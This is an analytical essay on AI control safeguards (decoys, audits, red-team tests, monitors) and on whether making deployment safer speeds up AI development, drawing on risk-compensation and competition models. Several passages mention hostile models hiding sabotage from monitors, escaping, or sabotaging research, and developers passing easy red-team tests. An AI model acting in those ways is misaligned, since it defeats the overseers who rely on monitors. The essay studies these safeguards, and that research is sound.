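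The company being tested can usually record everything its model reads, including an evaluator's private tasks. Under DORA, a bank's contract with outside testers must ensure that their handling of its data creates no risk for the bank. A contract for AI testing would also need to protect the evaluator, by having the company promise not to train on the evaluator's tasks. Outsiders would find it hard to verify that the company kept this promise.

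Testers can instead build on existing tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes tests of monitors in which agents pursued a second task alongside one from METR's existing collection, and another model was asked to notice the second task. Reusing tasks adds little new training material, and other researchers who know the collection can judge the results more easily. But models may have seen older tasks in training and recognise them. The tasks may also look nothing like the work that agents do inside the company, so outsiders learn less about the safeguards that matter most.

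A company can also test its safeguards on live systems, as banks do. Like planting decoys in real work, this creates almost no reusable tasks. However, the company decides who gets access, and nobody else can repeat the test. The test could also cause real damage. Bank control teams have to assess that risk beforehand and can suspend a test that gets out of control. The testers must remove whatever they left in the systems.

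Elicitation is harder to contain. Testers can use the instructions and tools that product engineers have developed for a model, which adds nothing to its abilities. But a setup made for customer support may not bring out everything the model can do against a monitor. If the testers develop a better one, they can keep it secret, but then readers can't tell how strong the red team was, and so can't judge how much 100 failed attempts show about the safeguards. The testers could still publish how many weeks they spent, how many distinct approaches they tried, what they knew about the safeguards, what help they were given and whether they found the planted weakness. Those facts would help an outsider judge the red team and would be of little use to someone building a better agent.

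## Whether safer deployment speeds up AI development

A red team's tools can end up in product work, but a decoy or a random audit gives product engineers little to copy. Either could still speed up AI by persuading a developer to put a stronger model to work. This is the deployment effect, and it works in steps:

1. A developer has a model that it considers too risky to sell, or to trust with important work.
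2. Better safeguards make the risk acceptable, so the developer starts using the model.
3. Customers pay for it, and copies of it write code and run experiments inside the company.
4. The money buys more chips and the extra labour speeds up research, so the next model arrives sooner.

Internal use may matter as much as sales. As Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A developer can use a model to write code without releasing it, if it trusts its safeguards enough to run the model on its own systems.

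Anthropic's releases in 2026 show how the early steps might look. In April the company gave a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations to help them secure their software, because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. In June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the general public. According to the company's announcement, Fable 5 had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

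It is harder to say how much the safeguards sped up the release. The selected organisations had two months to repair their software, which may also have made a general release more acceptable, and competitors may have added pressure. Measuring the deployment effect would require knowing how much later Anthropic would have released the model without the safeguards, and what it did with the extra income. The safeguards were also meant to stop customers from misusing the model, whereas the five control techniques mainly guard against the model itself, so a developer might give them less weight when deciding on a release.

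### When developers spend safety on speed

*Risk compensation* is the tendency to take more risks once something becomes safer. In the best-known study of it, published in 1975, Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies have found little or no such effect.

*Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to a single AI developer. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and the developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy, C. In the simplest version, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), and the developer values the outcome at C + k if there is no catastrophe and at 0 if there is one. The constant k is therefore how much better life without the system is than a catastrophe. The developer chooses C to maximise

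e^(−C/S) × (C + k),

which gives C = S − k, or C = 0 if S is less than k. If k is positive, more safety work then makes a catastrophe more likely, because the developer more than uses up the extra safety. The result changes if C has an upper limit. The table takes k = 1.

| Safety work, S | C chosen, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | C chosen, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
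|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

When S is 1, the developer deploys nothing and nothing goes wrong. Aircraft are similar. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once people flew regularly, further safety work made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly.

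The size of the effect therefore depends on how much developers are holding back. One commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that AI companies were holding back much, in which case safety work would be purely good. The author agreed that there was little restraint at the time but thought this could change. Restraint has since increased at least a little. Anthropic restricted a model in April 2026, and OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

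Competition could make the effect larger or smaller. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The company that finishes first is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The model assumes that when each company puts half of its computing power into capability research, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the changes in risk are more informative than the levels.

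Suppose safety research becomes 25 percent more productive. If the companies kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 61 percent, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tried, the companies lost between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain by going faster.

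This is much less than in the model with one developer, partly because companies that are already racing can't go much faster. Even if they put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, the race would take 14.6 months. Gan leaves out most of the deployment effect, because the companies place no value on income from customers and their stock of chips grows at a fixed rate however much they sell. The true loss could therefore be larger than a third.

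### What critics and defenders of control say

Critics of control research make a similar argument about AI labour. If a method gets useful work out of untrustworthy models, they expect developers to use it to speed up capability research at least as much as safety research.

Suppose AI far beyond human ability is 10 years away and a reliable way to align it is 15 years away. If untrustworthy models double the speed of both capability and safety research, these times fall to 5 and 7.5 years, and alignment still comes too late. Alignment can come first only if the models speed up safety research more than capability research, or if developers slow down for some other reason.

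A leading defender of control replied that this objection counts against anything that gives developers more options at that stage. The defender accepted that the objection could still be right, but thought improving the trade-off between safety and usefulness was a good bet. Control was never meant to be a complete plan, and preventing a hostile model from escaping or sabotaging research would be valuable in itself.

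The reply is right that the objection is broad. It also applies to better computer security, which could make a developer more willing to build a stronger model, and few people would oppose better security for that reason. But the objection can still be correct, and whether more options help depends on who chooses among them.

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* discusses how developers choose safety measures. A developer might share the concerns of safety researchers but have to hurry because of a competitor. Another might care less about safety but accept a limited burden from safety measures to satisfy its staff. In both cases, making a safeguard less burdensome should increase safety. A developer under pressure from regulators or the public might instead choose whatever satisfies them. It could commission an easy red-team test, announce that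 its safeguards had passed, and release the model sooner without making it much safer.

Redwood Research argues that outsiders can check control measures more reliably than they can check alignment, which would make it harder to cheat on such a test. It also points out that a developer with more resources may spend more on safety, because further gains in capability matter less to it. Part of the income from a safer release could therefore fund safety work. This benefit shrinks if competitors quickly copy the developer's advances and the race stays close.

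The reply also assumes that all control work gives developers more options, but a bad result from a decoy or a red-team test can remove an option.

Safeguards could also weaken the case for government action by preventing small incidents. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that visible incidents make companies and governments take AI risk more seriously, so work that prevents them may achieve less than it seems to. Its author thinks good control becomes very important once models could take over, but might do slight harm before then. Holding safeguards back for this reason would be risky because, as the author acknowledges, nobody knows when that point will come. Decoys and red-team tests can also provide warnings without a real incident, if developers publish the results.

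### Cautious and reckless developers

Another objection is that safeguards are optional. Cautious developers adopt them and slow down, while reckless developers attract more investment and overtake them. Without regulation, safety research could then leave the least careful developers with the most advanced models.

This argument depends on safeguards slowing a developer down, whereas the deployment effect depends on them speeding it up. Safeguards can do both, but the net effect on any one developer can only go one way. Audits take up reviewers' time, and red-teaming takes weeks. If the same safeguards let a cautious developer sell to hospitals or banks that would otherwise refuse, the income may more than make up for the delay. The deployment effect would then help cautious developers keep up with reckless ones, but it would also speed up the field as a whole.

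Helping the more cautious developer doesn't always improve safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers competing to build a powerful but dangerous system. In the model, a developer is more cautious if it believes safety is harder to achieve. Subsidising a developer that was much more cautious than its rivals usually improved safety, but subsidising one that was only somewhat more cautious often reduced it.

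A small subsidy can narrow the gap between developers, who then cut corners on safety to stay ahead. A large enough subsidy to one developer puts it so far ahead that its rivals can't catch up, and it can afford to spend on safety. If income from a safer product works like a subsidy, that income is most worrying when it lets a slightly more careful company catch up with the leader.

### More computing power, stricter rules and more customers

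Income from a safer product can also buy computing power. Jensen and colleagues studied a similar change, a fall in the price of computing power for every developer. In their model, a developer splits its computing power between performance, X_p, and safety, X_s. Performance is p = B × X_p^β, and safety is

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ).

Here s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so s = 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance. A and B are constants, and α and β describe how quickly extra computing power improves safety and performance. The exponent θ describes how much harder it is to make a system safe as its performance rises. A high θ means a large "safety tax", their term for the extra cost of deploying a safe system instead of an unsafe one that performs equally well.

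Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds are 4 to 1, and the developer quadruples its computing power for both purposes. The odds are then multiplied by 4^(α − θβ). They rise to about 5.7 to 1 if θ is 0.5, but fall to 2 to 1 if θ is 2. When identical developers choose how to split their computing power between the two purposes, cheaper computing power reduces safety whenever θ is greater than α/β.

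Extra income is therefore more dangerous if safety gets harder quickly as models improve. Control may well get harder quickly, because it depends on what models can do. But nobody has measured θ for any of the five techniques, and Jensen and colleagues had only limited evidence that safety improves with computing power in the way they assumed.

Safety rules can backfire even without a race. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyzes a developer that builds a general model and a specialist firm that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Both can spend money to make the model safer, which raises the revenue they share.

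In a simple case, the developer and the specialist each earn 1 for every unit of safety in the finished product, and each pays the square of the amount it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.5, so the product's safety is 1 and each makes 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Now suppose a law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety of at least 0.9, less than it already has. The developer can then add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the standard alone. The specialist still makes 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, so it stays in business. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, and safety falls from 1 to 0.9.

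Rules for both firms can avoid this. If the law requires the developer to add at least 0.55 and the finished product to reach 1.1, each firm makes about 0.80, and both the firms and the public are better off. Similarly, a developer might spend less on alignment if it knew its customers had to audit the model's work. That would cancel part of the benefit of control even if AI development did not speed up.

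*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) did not find this backfiring in a model with one AI provider and several competing customers. Minimum standards for either the provider or its customers increased investment in safety, though strict ones reduced profits and might slow the adoption of AI. The model covers ordinary failures, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and excludes catastrophic risk.

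Tsoy's equations include the start of the deployment effect. If m similar firms each have a total cost of c per unit of output, including AI fees and the cost of accidents, each produces an amount proportional to

(1 − c) / (2 + γ(m − 1)),

where γ measures how similar their products are, and 1 is the most any customer would pay. If a safer model reduces c from 0.5 to 0.4, output rises by 20 percent, and use of the AI rises with it. The model stops there. It does not cover what the provider does with the income, or the danger from the next system.

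### What acceleration costs

The AI safety company Conjecture argued in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) that safety researchers take too little care to avoid speeding up AI. A comment on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, apparently by Paul Christiano, replied with a rough estimate of the harm, based on three guesses:

- A is the number of safety researchers as a share of all AI researchers, perhaps 1 to 10 percent.
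- B is how much they speed up capabilities by accident, compared with working on capabilities directly, perhaps 10 percent.
- C is how much worse a month of faster capability progress is than a month of safety progress is good, perhaps 10 times.

For every month of safety progress, safety researchers also advance capabilities by A × B months. Each month of capabilities progress does C times as much harm as a month of safety progress does good, so the harm is A × B × C times the benefit. With the guesses above, that is 1 to 10 percent of the benefit.

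| A | B | C | Harm as a share of the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 100 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |

The commenter thought most of the disagreement was about B, the harm as a percentage of the benefit. Many people in AI safety seemed to put B closer to 100 percent, and some put it at 1,000 percent for good alignment work. The commenter put it at only about 1 percent, partly because AI progress also depends on things other than capability research, such as better chips and experience with products.

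The estimate was designed for research that spills over into capabilities, so it is less useful for the deployment effect. A decoy might have a B close to zero from spillover and still help to get a model released. But C gives a break-even point. If a month of acceleration is ten times as bad as a month of safety progress is good, a safeguard that advances safety by one month does net harm when it brings powerful AI forward by more than about three days.

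Christiano estimates that ChatGPT sped up AI development by one to four weeks. By that estimate, a safeguard that by itself made such a product possible would have to advance safety by 10 to 40 weeks to offset that. Few safeguards will have that much influence on a release, but a developer's safeguards as a whole might.

Conjecture also argued that small early gains compound. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow if progress is exponential. If capabilities double every year, a discovery that raises them by 6 percent puts the field one month ahead, and it stays one month ahead.

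Revenue is different if it permanently speeds up the field's progress, because the effect then grows over time. If extra revenue made progress 1 percent faster, a capability level five years away would arrive about 18 days sooner, and one ten years away about 36 days sooner. With C at 10, those 18 days would cancel about six months of safety progress.

Faster progress now may also mean slower progress later, because developers use up the easy gains. Another comment in the discussion gave the example of a year's acceleration that brings powerful AI forward by only half a year. If time close to the arrival of powerful AI is twice as valuable as time now, because safety researchers can do more with it, the two effects cancel out. The commenter still thought that by 2023 faster progress was probably harmful overall.

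### Leaving monitors to product teams

Safety researchers could avoid one source of acceleration by leaving monitors to product teams, who already have commercial reasons to build them. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* partly supports this. It argues that companies will do some safety work for commercial reasons, and that similar work by outsiders mostly replaces what the companies would have done. The commercial reasons became much stronger after the Hugging Face incident in July 2026.

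If a company would build a certain monitor in six months anyway, a safety researcher who builds it today gains only six months of better monitoring. Any boost to the company's products also comes only six months sooner, so both the safety benefit and the harm from faster AI development are smaller. The better reason not to build the monitor is that the researcher could spend the time on work the company would never do.

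However, product teams will not cover everything that matters. They can improve a monitor by teaching it to recognise common mistakes, but may never test whether it notices an agent hiding sabotage from it. Customers are unlikely to complain about sabotage they can't see. Tsoy also found that an AI provider may spend too little even on ordinary safety, because its customers get part of the benefit. If safety researchers stopped working on monitors altogether, developers might end up with monitors that please customers but fail against a hostile model.

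The loss could be large compared with the acceleration it avoids. The spillover estimate includes a guess that abandoning 30 percent of safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as cutting all topics back evenly, because the people who moved would crowd into the remaining ones. If monitor research had a B of 50 percent, five times the original guess, with A at 10 percent and C at 10, the harm would still be only half the benefit. The case for leaving monitors out altogether therefore depends on a higher B or C, or on a strong deployment effect. If the main worry is the deployment effect, working on audits or decoys instead may not help much, because they can also persuade a developer to release a model.

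### Control and human misuse

Safer deployment also affects what people can do with AI. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a trade-off. Alignment is meant to prevent a powerful model from developing its own aims, which might lead it to take control from people, but a model that does what its users want can help malicious users do great harm. They argue that many current alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely. For example, training a model on human feedback makes it more helpful, including to someone planning an attack, and a developer with bad intentions could use the same training to make a model serve them.

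They do not think this trade-off is unavoidable, and they name control methods, robustness and especially good governance as ways to reduce the risk of misuse. Control might help partly because a check on an agent's actions does not depend on whose idea the action was. For example, a monitor can stop an agent from copying a hospital's patient records whether the agent or its user wanted the data.

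This works only against people who can't turn the monitor off. A company's own leaders usually can, and so can anyone who steals the model and runs it elsewhere. Control may also make misuse by insiders easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that people can't carry out elaborate plans with a model that doesn't reliably follow their goals. If control makes such a model dependable enough to use, it removes that obstacle. So control may avoid the trade-off for ordinary customers but not for the people who run the safeguards.

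### How a limit on speed would change the answer

All these estimates assume that developers are free to turn extra money and labour into faster progress. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law that would restrict this. It would let the government block risky training and require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A fixed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the part of the deployment effect that comes from AI labour speeding up research, but would not remove it. A developer could not use the new model to help develop its successor until the wait ended, however good the developer's safeguards were. It could still use the model afterwards, and it could still spend money from sales on chips.

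A limit on speed itself would do more. In Gan's example, more productive safety research reduced the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 66 percent when companies were free to speed up. A law holding them to their original speed would have preserved the whole gain, reducing the chance to 63 percent. The best common rule that slowed all three companies and delayed the end of the race by no more than a year would reduce it to 47 percent, even without better safety research. One company slowing down alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down by a smaller amount.

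Safety rules without a speed limit have a weaker effect. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't restrict how fast they develop AI. In Gan's model, requiring companies to spend 25 percent of their computing power on safety instead of 5 percent lowered the chance of catastrophe to about 54 percent, but the companies put all the rest into capability research. Real companies would keep some for their customers, so the model probably overstates how much would go to capability research.

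A law could also make the deployment effect stronger. If a company had to show that its current model was under control before the government let it train the next one, better audits and red-team tests would help it get permission sooner. They would not have this effect under a fixed limit on the speed of AI development. If governments could enforce that limit on every serious competitor, including those abroad, safety researchers would have much less reason to avoid monitors or other methods that also improve products, because developers could not use those improvements to go faster.
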